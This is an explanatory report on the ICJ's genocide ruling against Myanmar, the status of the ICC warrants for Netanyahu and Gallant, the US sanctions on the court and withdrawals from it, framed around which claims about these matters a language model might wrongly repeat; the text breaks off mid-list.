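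The majority's case is strongest on the attacks against people who were already fleeing, because an army that only wanted the Rohingya to leave had little reason to attack them on the way out. But such attacks also fit collective punishment, so the majority had to rely as well on its view that the violence was too extreme to be mere punishment. That is a judgment about the evidence, and experienced judges disagreed about it.

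The court decides by majority, so a judgment passed by nine votes binds as fully as a unanimous one, and the split vote does not make the finding provisional. It would also be misleading to say that six judges "cleared" Myanmar.

### The 2007 Bosnia judgment

Bosnia and Herzegovina had accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. In 2007 the ICJ found that members of the Army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb army, had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and for failing to cooperate with the UN tribunal prosecuting the perpetrators, but not for the army's acts or for complicity in them.

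In this judgment, the ICJ did not hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide, but it did find that Serbia broke its duties to prevent and punish it. People sometimes shorten this to "The ICJ found Serbia guilty of genocide" or "The ICJ cleared Serbia", and both are false.

The Srebrenica killings met the court's strict test for intent, but the killers were not acting for Serbia in the legal sense. In the Myanmar case, the killers mostly belonged to the state's army, so the main dispute was over intent. In the court's other full judgment of this kind, *Croatia v. Serbia* in 2015, the judges found that both sides had committed serious crimes but not that either had meant to destroy a group, so the claims failed.

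### What became false overnight?

The table shows how the ruling affected several sentences that a model might have learned before it.

| Sentence | 18 November 2026 | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "The ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide." | True | False |
| "The ICJ has not decided whether Myanmar committed genocide." | True | False |
| "Srebrenica is the only place where the ICJ has found that genocide occurred." | True | False |
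| "The ICJ has not ruled on whether Myanmar obeyed the 2020 order." | True | False |
| "In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts." | True | True |
| "In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide." | True | True |
| "Myanmar denies that it committed genocide." | True | True |
| "The ICJ has not decided whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza." | True | True |

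The four sentences that became false all state a current status using words such as "never", "not" or "only". They were true because something had not happened yet. The sentence about Gaza is of the same type and will become false when the court decides South Africa's case on the merits. The two sentences that begin with a date report what the court did at that time, so later events cannot make them false.

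Old sentences of this kind stay online. In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* correctly stated, in the present tense, that the court's only clear finding of genocide concerns Srebrenica. A model that finds this article through a web search could repeat the claim today.

Checking the publication date doesn't always help. Martin wrote his introduction to the case before the ruling and posted it just afterwards, on 19 November. The text still describes the judgment as yet to come, although an editorial note explains the timing. A model that read only the date and a paragraph from the middle could easily conclude that the court had not ruled by 19 November.

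### Final, but only for two states

Article 60 of the ICJ's Statute rules out an appeal, but either party can ask the court to interpret a judgment if they disagree about what it means. Article 61 allows the court to revise a judgment only if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither the party nor the court knew when the judgment was given, and only if the party's ignorance was not due to negligence. A new argument about evidence the court already had is not enough. The party must apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment.

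Bosnia's ten-year period for seeking revision of the judgment ended in February 2017. A lawyer applied a few days earlier, but the court took no action because the country's presidency had not authorised the application.

Under Article 59, the judgment binds only The Gambia and Myanmar. But eleven other states intervened in the case, and according to Human Rights Watch, the court's interpretation of the points they addressed is binding on them too. Germany, one of the eleven, is also defending itself against Nicaragua's accusation that it facilitated genocide in Gaza. Neither Israel nor South Africa intervened.

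The court did not try Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded Myanmar's armed forces in 2017 and is now the country's president, so it is wrong to say the court found him guilty of genocide.

Myanmar rejected the ruling the next day. A government spokeswoman called it unfair and noted that not all 15 judges had agreed, the Los Angeles Times reports. This political response doesn't affect the judgment's legal force, but it does matter for whether Myanmar will comply. The Gambia can turn to the UN Security Council for enforcement, but Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’* notes that China, a partner of Myanmar's government, holds a veto there and has raised concerns about judicial overreach. The Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment, according to Human Rights Watch.

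Since the ruling, a model can cite a court when it gives a legal conclusion on Myanmar, but it still cannot say that the Rohingya have received compensation or can safely go home.

### What does the ruling mean for the case against Israel?

The judges made no finding about Israel, and lawyers disagree about how much of the reasoning will carry over to South Africa's case.

Diana Buttu, a lawyer and former spokesperson for the Palestinian Authority, thinks the Myanmar ruling helps South Africa's case against Israel. In The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case*, she says the ruling shows that a state can commit genocide without trying to wipe out an entire population. That is correct, but the Genocide Convention already says "in whole or in part", and the court's January 2024 order had already described Palestinians in Gaza as a substantial part of the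 Palestinian group. She also argues that statements by Israeli officials make intent clearer in Gaza than it was in Myanmar, but the court has not yet ruled on intent in the Gaza case.

Some critics of the judgment also expect it to help South Africa. In *‘Completely incoherent’*, Weiss (2026) quotes Yuval Shany, an Israeli expert on international law, who says that the formal standard is the same but that "it has become easier to prove genocide" because the court considered a wider range of evidence together. Weiss suggests that the judges could therefore look at Israel's blockade of Gaza and its earlier conflicts with Hamas, as well as the war that began in October 2023.

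Weiss also describes Navi Pillay, who chaired a UN commission that accused Israel of genocide in 2025, as a judge on the ICJ. But Pillay sat only as an ad hoc judge in the Myanmar case. A party chose her for that case alone, so the appointment gives her no vote in South Africa's case.

Israel says its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*. After the Myanmar ruling, Israel cannot win just by showing a military aim, but it can still win if the evidence can reasonably be explained without an intent to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group.

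The facts also differ in a way that may favour Israel. Milanovic points out on EJIL: Talk! that Myanmar's forces killed most of their victims when they already had them in their power, whereas most deaths in Gaza have come from the fighting itself. In the Myanmar judgment, the court said that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war allow it. Israel therefore cannot defeat the accusation just by proving that its strikes were lawful, but it can still argue that lawful strikes suggest a military purpose rather than genocidal intent.

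Buttu also argues that Israel's failure to obey the court's interim orders is evidence of genocidal intent. The Myanmar judgment gives this little direct support, because the judges dealt with Myanmar's breach of the 2020 order in a separate chapter, after they had reached their conclusion on intent. But Myanmar's refusal to let investigators in did count against it. Because Myanmar had helped to create the gaps in the evidence, the court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", in a passage Akin quotes. South Africa could make a similar argument if Israel keeps out the UN investigators whom the court told it in May 2024 to admit.

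## What does an ICC arrest warrant establish, and how do the November 2024 warrants stand?

An ICC arrest warrant means that judges found enough evidence to justify an arrest. That evidence comes from the prosecutor alone, and it has to meet only the lowest of the three standards of proof that a case must meet before a conviction. The cases against Netanyahu and Gallant have met only this lowest standard. Israel also denies that the court has jurisdiction over the two men, and the judges have not yet ruled on the substance of its objection.

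### Three standards of proof

The Rome Statute requires stronger evidence at each successive stage of a case. For each stage, the table gives the test, a sentence that would then be true of a suspect, and one that would still overstate what the court has found.

| Stage | What the judges must find | True | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant (Article 58) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | "ICC judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he committed the crime." | "The ICC has put him on trial." |
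| Confirmation of charges (Article 61) | Substantial grounds to believe it | "ICC judges sent him to trial for the crime." | "The ICC found that he committed the crime." |
| Verdict (Article 66) | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | "The ICC convicted him of the crime." | "His conviction is final" (while he can still appeal) |

Some cases fail after judges issue a warrant. In 2010 ICC judges issued a warrant for Callixte Mbarushimana, a leader of a Rwandan rebel group, but in 2011 they refused to confirm the charges and the court released him. In 2014 judges confirmed the charges against Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, but the trial judges acquitted him in 2019.

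An ICC warrant for genocide is much weaker evidence of genocide than an ICJ judgment, as the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, shows. In 2009 the ICC judges left genocide out of his first warrant because an intent to destroy a group was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. That test is close to the one the ICJ applied to Myanmar. Appeals judges ruled that it was too strict for a warrant, and a second warrant in 2010 included genocide.

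For Netanyahu and Gallant, the next step would be to confirm the charges. The Statute requires the accused to be present at trial, but it allows judges to confirm charges without a suspect who has fled or cannot be found, as they did in 2025 for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony. Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026) found no sign in August 2026 that the prosecutors intended to do this. The article urges them to, mainly because it would be the best answer to claims that the warrants lack evidence. Netanyahu has called the accusation of a deliberate starvation policy "ridiculous". A hearing would also be a risk for the prosecutors, since judges who accepted the evidence for a warrant might find it too weak for a trial.

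### Which crimes do the warrants cover?

The court has not published the warrants, so outsiders rely on what the International Criminal Court announced on 21 November 2024. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Netanyahu and Gallant bear criminal responsibility for:

- the war crime of starvation as a method of warfare;
- the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts;
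- the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, as civilian superiors who failed to prevent or punish the attacks.

The evidence for attacks on civilians was thin. The judges wrote that the prosecutor's material allowed them to make findings on only two incidents.

The alleged crimes run from at least 8 October 2023 until at least 20 May 2024, the day the prosecutor applied for the warrants. Israel's total blockade of aid to Gaza in the spring of 2025 falls outside that period, so a model should not describe it as one of the crimes in the warrants.

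The prosecutor never asked for a warrant for genocide, so the claim that "the ICC wants Netanyahu for genocide" is false. He alleged extermination, a crime against humanity that involves mass killing, including by depriving people of food or medicine. The judges could not conclude that the material met every element of that crime, but they accepted the allegation of murder for some deaths from lack of food, water and medical supplies.

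The judges accepted the allegation of extermination against Mohammed Deif, the Hamas commander, along with allegations of murder, torture, rape, hostage-taking and other crimes. The prosecutor had also sought warrants for two other Hamas leaders, Ismail Haniyeh and Yahya Sinwar, but withdrew those requests after both men died. The Coalition for the ICC's *ICC judges issue three arrest warrants* notes that court documents call Deif "Mohammed Diab Ibrahim Al-Masri", so a search for his case may need that name.

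The judges ended Deif's case in February 2025 because he had died, without deciding whether he was guilty. The court's only public warrants in its Palestine investigation now appear to be the two for Israelis. A model that reported only those warrants would suggest that the court had never pursued Hamas, so it should also mention the three Hamas leaders who have died.

More warrants may follow. Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026) relays a Middle East Eye report from May 2026 that prosecutors had confidentially applied for a warrant for Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister. The alleged crimes, all in the West Bank, included forced displacement, persecution and apartheid. Prosecutors had also reviewed evidence for two further applications, one of them against Itamar Ben Gvir, the national security minister. This is an Iranian newspaper's secondhand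 account of a confidential filing. Even if it is right, there is no warrant for Smotrich unless the judges approve the application.

### Israel's case against jurisdiction

Israel has not joined the Rome Statute, so the case depends on whether Palestine's membership gives the court jurisdiction over Gaza. In its September 2024 challenge, Israel argues that Palestine is not a sovereign state and so cannot give the court jurisdiction over territory (State of Israel, 2024). It also argues that even if an entity without sovereignty could accept the court's jurisdiction, the judges would first have to examine what powers that entity actually has. The Oslo Accords matter to this second argument because they put limits on Palestinian courts.

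Even the name of the case is disputed. The judges had Israel change the cover of its filing from "Situation in Palestine" to "Situation in the State of Palestine". Israel complied but stated in a footnote that the change did not affect its position. A model that uses the official name is not taking a side on statehood, but it may need to explain this to the user.

Israel's opponents answer the statehood objection with the court's 2021 ruling that Palestine counts as a state under the Statute. According to JNS, a dissent called this circular because the ruling treated Palestine as a state on the grounds that it had joined the Statute, which only states can join. This is a real gap in the majority's reasoning. But otherwise three criminal judges would have had to decide whether Palestine is a state, a question on which the world's governments disagree.

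If the prosecutors are right that joining the Statute delegates nothing, the limits in the Oslo Accords do not apply to the court. JNS objects that the court could then try people whom none of the states involved had the power to try. Lawyers on the court's side also distinguish between having jurisdiction and being free to use it. They argue that a promise not to prosecute Israelis restrains Palestinian courts but does not show that Palestine lacks jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory. The ICC's judges have not yet chosen between these positions.

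Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser raise a narrower problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026). They argue that when the Palestinian leadership joined the Statute in January 2015, it had no governmental authority in Gaza, the territory the warrants concern. Other governments' later recognition of Palestine does not answer this argument, which is about who governed Gaza in 2015. But states do not normally lose their rights over territory when an armed group seizes it, so the argument is weak unless Palestine's statehood is also in doubt.

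### From the 2021 ruling to the appeal of April 2025

The Palestinian government referred the situation to Fatou Bensouda, then the court's prosecutor. She concluded that the conditions for an investigation were met, but first asked the judges which territory it could cover, according to Al-Haq's *Palestine & The ICC* (2026). In February 2021 they answered that it could cover Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. Lieber Institute's *The ICC Palestine Case in the Aftermath of the Arrest Warrants Decisions* explains that they left the Oslo Accords for later because they thought the issue should come up if the prosecutor asked for warrants.

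Karim Khan, Bensouda's successor, asked for the warrants in May 2024, and Israel challenged the court's jurisdiction that September. According to Opinio Juris' *The PTC Decisions on Israel's Legal Challenges to the Arrest Warrants* (2024), several states, organisations and individuals had made a similar argument to the judges in July. Khan replied that Israel's challenge was premature because nobody could contest jurisdiction before the judges had issued a warrant. He also argued that Israel had no right to bring this kind of challenge, because Article 19 of the Statute reserves it for states whose acceptance of jurisdiction is "required", and the court no longer needed Israel's acceptance once Palestine had joined.

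The judges agreed with him in the ICC's *Decision on Israel's challenge to the jurisdiction of the Court* (2024) and issued the warrants on the same day. Judges had now put off the Oslo question twice, in 2021 because there was no request for a warrant yet and in 2024 because there was no warrant yet. This helps explain why Israel's supporters accuse the court of avoiding the question.

Israel appealed and partly won. On 24 April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ruled, in a passage JURIST quotes, that the lower judges had committed "an error of law" by not dealing properly with Israel's arguments about its legal basis for bringing the challenge. It reversed their decision and told them to rule on the substance of the challenge.

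The appeals judges did not decide whether Palestine is a state, what the Oslo Accords mean for the court or whether the court has jurisdiction. They left the warrants in place, and The Jewish Chronicle (2025) was wrong to report that they had "frozen" the case.

The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the substance of the jurisdiction challenge. In September 2026 Tehran Times still listed the challenge as one of two Israeli proceedings in progress, though it called them appeals. Keshkentii and Plesser write, in an abstract that Legal Theory Blog published on 30 November 2026, that the court has never examined Palestinian statehood on the merits. By then the case had been back with the lower chamber for nineteen months.

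### Why can a warrant stand while its legal basis is contested?

Under Article 58, a warrant stays in effect until the court orders otherwise, so even serious doubts about its basis do not cancel it. Under Article 19, a challenge to jurisdiction does not affect the validity of a warrant the court has already issued.

It is therefore normal for judges to settle jurisdiction long after a warrant is issued. In a recent example from Libya, the ICC issued a warrant in January 2025 for Osama Elmasry Njeem, who allegedly ran prisons in Tripoli, and his challenge reached the judges in April 2026. ICC (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 they unanimously found that the court has jurisdiction, but disagreed about its basis. Two relied on a 2011 Security Council resolution and the third on a declaration by Libya. The judges have not yet decided whether the case is admissible.

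Israel's challenge is more awkward for the court because Israel filed it two months before the warrants were issued, so the rule in Article 19 does not clearly protect the warrants. On 9 May 2025 Israel asked the judges to withdraw or annul the warrants and to suspend the investigation. The judges refused both requests in July. According to TRT World, they let the investigation continue because the Statute requires a suspension only when a state challenges admissibility. TRT World also reports that they reaffirmed the court's jurisdiction, but Israel's challenge to jurisdiction was still open.

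Israel then asked for permission to appeal, which the judges refused on 17 October 2025. Human Rights Voices' *Israel & the International Criminal Court*, an advocacy site's collection of court documents, reproduces extracts from that decision. Israel argued that, because the appeals judges had reversed the decision of November 2024, the lower judges were back where they had been just before they issued the warrants, but with an unanswered challenge that they should have answered first. It also argued that the warrants relied on the 2021 ruling, and that the appeals judges had undermined this reliance when they criticised the lower judges for treating that ruling as final without enough explanation.

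The lower judges answered that the Appeals Chamber knew about the warrants in April 2025. Israel had explicitly asked it to declare them void. The Appeals Chamber instead told the lower judges to rule on jurisdiction "at the present stage", and they reasoned that it would have given different instructions if its decision had automatically affected the warrants. They also ruled that Israel could not use a second appeal to repeat a question the Appeals Chamber had already declined to address.

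This is a reasonable reading of the April judgment, but no appeals judge has decided whether the chamber should have dealt with Israel's challenge before it issued the warrants. An article in IJL's *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, stresses that the Appeals Chamber kept the warrants even though its ruling had put the court's jurisdiction in doubt. That description is fair, but the ruling did not find that the court lacks jurisdiction. An accurate answer would be that the warrants are in force and that judges have yet to rule on Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction.

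### The appeal that Israel lost in December 2025

A separate dispute concerned notice. Under Article 18, the prosecutor must notify states before investigating, and a state then has one month to say that it is investigating the crimes itself and ask the prosecutor to defer to it. Bensouda sent Israel this notice in 2021. Just Security calls Israel's response at the time "evasive". Israel did not ask for a deferral until 1 May 2024, and the prosecutor's office rejected the request as too late.

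Israel argued that it should have received a new notice because the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed had created a new situation, or had at least changed the investigation substantially. It pointed out that seven member states had sent the prosecutor new referrals in 2023 and 2024, as ASIL reports. The lower judges rejected Israel's argument in November 2024. The Appeals Chamber dismissed a first appeal in April 2025 because Israel needed permission to bring it, and the lower judges gave that permission in May.

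On 15 December 2025 the Appeals Chamber rejected the second appeal by three votes to two, deciding only that the 2021 notice covers events after 7 October 2023. JURIST's *ICC appeals chamber affirms jurisdiction to investigate alleged war crimes in Gaza* describes the outcome as a ruling on jurisdiction. The Express Tribune's *ICC rejects Israeli bid to halt Gaza war probe* (2025), a Reuters report, more carefully calls the appeal one of a series of Israeli challenges.

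Israel still has another way to stop the case. Under Article 17, the ICC must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating it. Opinio Juris' *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel's Appeals* (2025) explains that Israel would have to investigate Netanyahu and Gallant themselves, for substantially the same conduct. JNS argues that Article 17 already protects Israel because its courts are independent and often rule against the government, but those qualities matter only if Israel has such an investigation.

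### The prosecutor's removal

On 24 July 2026 the ICC's member states dismissed the prosecutor, Karim Khan, over allegations, which he denies, that he sexually assaulted a member of his staff. In a secret ballot, 82 of the 125 members voted to remove him, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). The Statute requires an absolute majority of members, or 63. Khan's deputies had been running the prosecutor's office since May 2025.

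The vote did not affect the warrants. A prosecutor applies for a warrant, but judges issue it, and only judges can cancel it. The prosecutor's office can ask them to, but it has not. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, told CNN in September 2026 that her office had taken "no steps" to withdraw the warrants and was still investigating, Tehran Times reports. Mame Mandiaye Niang, who took over as interim chief prosecutor, hopes that Netanyahu will one day appear in court, according to The Times of Israel's *ICC interim chief prosecutor hopes Netanyahu, Putin will end up on dock*.

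The judges have not yet ruled on a request to disqualify Khan, according to Keshkentii and Plesser. Much of the request is now pointless because Khan has been dismissed and no longer works on the case. It could still matter if the judges accepted that his part in the application had tainted the warrants. A model whose training data ends before his dismissal will probably still call Khan the ICC's prosecutor.

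### The duty to arrest and the dispute over immunity

The main legal argument against the duty of ICC members to arrest Netanyahu is that a serving prime minister has immunity. JNS relies on a 2002 ICJ judgment, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Belgium, that national courts cannot prosecute another country's serving foreign minister. The ICJ described heads of state and government as having the same protection. But it also said in that judgment that such immunity need not prevent a trial before an international court with jurisdiction, and gave the ICC as an example.

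Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, an official position does not exempt anyone from the court's jurisdiction, and immunity does not bar the court from exercising it. Under Article 98, the court may not ask a state to surrender someone if doing so would violate that state's obligations on immunity towards a third state, unless the third state waives the immunity. If Israel's prime minister has immunity from arrest in, say, Germany, Article 98 seems to protect him, because a treaty that Israel never joined cannot remove Israel's rights.

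The ICC's appeals judges avoided this conclusion in 2019, in a case about Jordan's failure to arrest al-Bashir. They ruled that heads of state have never had immunity before international courts under customary international law (the unwritten law that binds all states). This holds even when national police make the arrest, because the police are acting on the court's behalf. On this reasoning, there is no immunity for Article 98 to protect or for Israel to waive.

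Critics reply that the judges had little state practice to support such a rule, and that a German police officer who arrests a foreign leader is still an agent of Germany. In al-Bashir's case the court had a second argument, since the Security Council had referred Sudan to it and ordered Sudan to cooperate. The Council has issued no such order for Israel, so the case for arresting Netanyahu while he is in office depends on the disputed customary rule.

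The closest precedent is Mongolia's failure to arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the ICC wants over the deportation of Ukrainian children, when he visited in September 2024. Russia is not a member of the court either, and the Security Council never referred the situation in Ukraine to it. Mongolia argued that Putin had immunity, but in October 2024 the judges rejected this and found that Mongolia had breached its duty to arrest him.

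In July 2025 they made the same finding against Hungary, which had welcomed Netanyahu that April. Hungary had argued that the Statute had never become part of Hungarian law, but a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Hungary also announced during the visit that it would leave the court, but a withdrawal takes effect only after a year, so it was still bound by the Statute at the time.

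The judges referred both countries to the assembly of member states. The Statute sets no penalty for a member that refuses to make an arrest, so a government willing to be criticized can ignore the duty with few legal consequences. The duty is still binding, so the claim that "Hungary was free to let Netanyahu visit" is false on the court's view of the law, although nobody stopped Hungary.

A member's duty is less clear when a wanted person only flies over its territory. A state is sovereign in its airspace, so the duty to arrest arguably applies there too. But the Statute has no rule about forcing an aircraft to land, and the findings against Mongolia and Hungary offer little guidance because both leaders had landed. A model should treat this as an open question and not accuse a government of a breach just because it let Netanyahu's plane cross its airspace.

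### Does it matter that Netanyahu may leave office?

Netanyahu was still prime minister on 3 December 2026, but only as a caretaker, according to Arab News' *Eisenkot races ahead in Israel PM bid after torpedo attempt backfires*. The election of 27 October had been inconclusive. Lubell (2026), in *Israel's Eisenkot back on track in bid to oust Netanyahu*, describes Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, as close to forming a minority government. The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires* reports that he had until 6 December to do so, and that Israel's president could then give him another 14 days.

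A change of government would not affect the warrant. In the ICC's view, member states have the same duty to arrest Netanyahu whether or not he is in office.

Netanyahu's departure from office would matter to governments that reject the ICC's view on immunity. The broad immunity that the ICJ described in 2002 protects people while they are in office, including a caretaker prime minister. A former leader keeps at most a narrower immunity for official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers international crimes. A government that refused to arrest Netanyahu because he was prime minister would need a new argument once Eisenkot replaced him. Gallant had left the defence ministry sixteen days before the judges issued his warrant, so he could not have used a serving minister's immunity even then.

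## Do sanctions and withdrawals change the law or only its enforcement?

US sanctions have not cancelled any ICC warrant or freed any member state from its duty to carry one out. They are American law, and they put pressure on the court by cutting it and its staff off from banks and other services. Withdrawing from the Rome Statute does change a country's legal duties, but only a year after it gives formal notice, and some duties continue even then. A model should not treat US sanctions or Hungary's decision to leave the ICC as evidence that the warrant for Netanyahu has lapsed.

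### The American measures since 2020

Trump first authorised sanctions on ICC officials in June 2020, over the court's Afghanistan investigation. President Biden revoked the sanctions in April 2021, and the American Civil Liberties Union then dropped a lawsuit against them, according to JNS's *Court freezes Trump's ICC sanctions*. In February 2025 Trump signed a similar order, Executive Order 14203, which is the legal basis for every later measure in the table. Most of the dates come from National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* and from licences issued by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, such as *General License No. 12* (2026).

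| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Trump's first order |
| 1 April 2021 | Biden revokes it |
| 6 February 2025 | Trump's second order; sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| 5 June 2025 | Sanctions on four judges |
| 9 July 2025 | Sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories |
| 20 August 2025 | Sanctions on two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| 4 September 2025 | Sanctions on three Palestinian human rights groups |
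| 18 December 2025 | Sanctions on two appeals judges |
| 18 August 2026 | Sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior prosecutor, Abdoulaye Seye |
| 9 October 2026 | Sanctions on the court itself |

The US often sanctioned ICC officials because of particular decisions. Three of the four officials it sanctioned in August 2025 had worked on the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, and the fourth had worked on Afghanistan, according to JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials*. In December it sanctioned two appeals judges three days after they rejected Israel's appeal about notice. JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025) quotes the official reason, their "illegitimate targeting of Israel".

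In August 2026 the court counted 13 people under sanctions: nine of its eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and one staff member, according to ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*. The State Department counts 17 people, according to National Law Review. Its figure probably also includes Albanese and the three Palestinian groups, who do not work for the court.

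### Why does the US object to the court?

Trump's 2025 order protects Americans, as well as citizens and lawful residents of US allies such as Israel that have not accepted the ICC's jurisdiction. OFAC records in its regulations his finding that any ICC effort to investigate, arrest or prosecute these people is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security. He needed such a finding to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions.

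The United States mainly argues that the court has no authority over Americans because the country never consented to its jurisdiction by joining the Rome Statute. DW reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also sees the court as a threat to US personnel who carry out immigration policy or attack suspected drug boats in international waters. The concern about boats has some legal basis, because the Statute also covers crimes on board ships registered in a member state.

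The court's supporters answer that a country can try a foreigner for a murder on its soil without asking the foreigner's government, and that ICC members have given the court a similar power. The comparison is weaker for officials who carry out their government's policy, which is one reason immunity matters so much in this dispute.

When the US sanctioned the whole court, the foreign ministers of Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five EU countries declared their "continued and unwavering support" for its independence, according to WAM (2026). The UN secretary-general also condemned the sanctions. On 2 November Akane told the UN General Assembly that the sanctions strike at the "sovereign equality of states", quoted in Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. Both sides appeal to sovereignty, the US to defend its right to stay outside the court and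 Akane to defend the right of other states to have one.

### What do the sanctions do?

Since 9 October 2026, the sanctions have frozen any of the court's property that is in the United States or held by Americans. They also forbid Americans to give the court funds, goods or services, or to receive them from it, unless an exemption or licence applies. The court's employees are not sanctioned just because they work there.

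Foreign companies can also be liable if they cause an American to break the rules, and the US can sanction them for giving "material support" to a person or body on its list, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions*. A European bank that needs access to dollars may therefore refuse to serve the court, although no European law requires it to.

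On the same day, the Treasury issued four licences that soften the sanctions. The broadest, General License 13, lets people continue or wind down many existing dealings with the court until 7 April 2027, 180 days after the announcement. Under certain conditions, it covers members' contributions, salaries, rent and insurance, according to Libnanews' *CPI*. The other three deal with telecommunications and enterprise software, pensions, and people in the court's custody.

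The sanctions are already in force, and the licence that grants the broadest exemption from them is due to expire on 7 April. The news report *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) wrongly describes the sanctions themselves as "due to take effect" on that date. A model can give the date, but it should not assume that the licence will end then, since the Treasury could extend it.

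The sanctions had practical effects long before October. Khan lost access to his email, according to a May 2025 Associated Press report that JNS cites. Three of the judges have said in a lawsuit that they cannot use their credit cards or get banking services, which they call "tantamount to the financial death penalty" (quoted in Fredly, 2026, *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges*).

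Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, which relies on reporting by the Associated Press and JusticeInfo, reports that the court has adapted by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, dropping a French insurance company and giving employees some of their 2026 pay early. Banking remains its most pressing problem, and diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money. A project to give victims medical care fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation pulled out because of the sanctions.

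Infokava also writes that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies. This overstates their current effect, because one of the licences allows "Certain Transactions Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", according to the Treasury notice in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The court's move away from Microsoft does not show that every American supplier has had to stop serving it.

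None of this affects the validity of a warrant. Only ICC judges can cancel one, and Akane confirmed on 2 November that the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still outstanding. The sanctions do not change member states' duties either, because one country's domestic law cannot amend a treaty between other countries. The US also cannot close the court. Rubio promised in July 2026 to take it apart "brick by brick, if necessary", but JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) pointed out that only the court's member states can dissolve it.

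The sanctions could still determine what happens in practice. A court that cannot pay its staff will work more slowly or stop, even if all its warrants remain valid.

### The New York rulings of 23 November 2026

On 23 November Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled in two cases about the sanctions. The government won most of one and lost the other. The JNS headline was "International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions", and the Common Dreams headline was "'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC". Both are accurate, but a model that found only one of these articles would give only half of the answer.

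Three ICC judges, Kimberly Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, had sued over the sanctions on them. They argued that Trump had exceeded his powers under IEEPA. Prost and Bossa also argued that the freezing of their New York bank accounts violated their constitutional rights. Furman rejected these claims. He wrote that the sanctions were "sharp—and some would say, regrettable—departures" from American tradition, but that he was not free to second-guess them.

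Furman let one claim continue, that the government had acted arbitrarily when it chose these three judges. Fredly reports that he refused to suspend the sanctions in the meantime because, without the government's record of its reasons, he could not find that the judges were likely to win. It is therefore accurate to say that Furman upheld the president's authority to issue the order, but not that the judges' case is over.

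The other case was about speech. Trump's order forbids services to sanctioned people and bodies, and two advocacy groups argued that this stopped them from sending evidence to the ICC. One of them, the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, had held back a submission because it feared prosecution, according to Mail & Guardian's *US court blocks sanctions on groups assisting ICC Gaza investigation* (2026). Furman ruled for the groups on 13 October, but his ruling covered only them. A judge in Maine had made a similarly limited ruling for two human rights advocates in July 2025.

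On 23 November Furman extended the protection to "anyone who provides or receives speech-based services" that the First Amendment covers. The government objected that in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court generally limited court orders like this one to the people who sue. Furman answered that *CASA* does not necessarily rule out wider protection when a law restricts too much speech.

Eugene Kontorovich, a law professor who supports the sanctions, told JNS that the case was a "sideshow" because the government had never targeted the two groups. But people can have good reason to keep quiet before the government acts, and the October ruling had already found that the groups were likely to succeed. The ruling is narrower than some celebrations suggest. It leaves in place the sanctions on the court, Albanese and the Palestinian groups, and Americans still cannot send the court money.

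Furman gave the parties until 1 December to propose wording for his final order. News coverage up to 25 November does not mention an appeal, although Hillel Neuer, director of the advocacy group UN Watch, urged the government to file one. A model should check for a final order and an appeal before it describes the ruling as current. Neither case decides whether the ICC has jurisdiction over Israelis or Americans, because Furman was applying American law.

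### Which countries are leaving?

News reports often say that a country "has left" the ICC when its government has only said that it wants to. A withdrawal goes through three stages:

- An announcement has no effect under the Statute, even if the government says that it is leaving at once. Chad, Venezuela and Naoero (formerly Nauru) had announced plans to leave by 25 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.
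- A formal notice to the UN secretary-general starts the one-year period. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their exits in September 2025 and had filed notices a year later.
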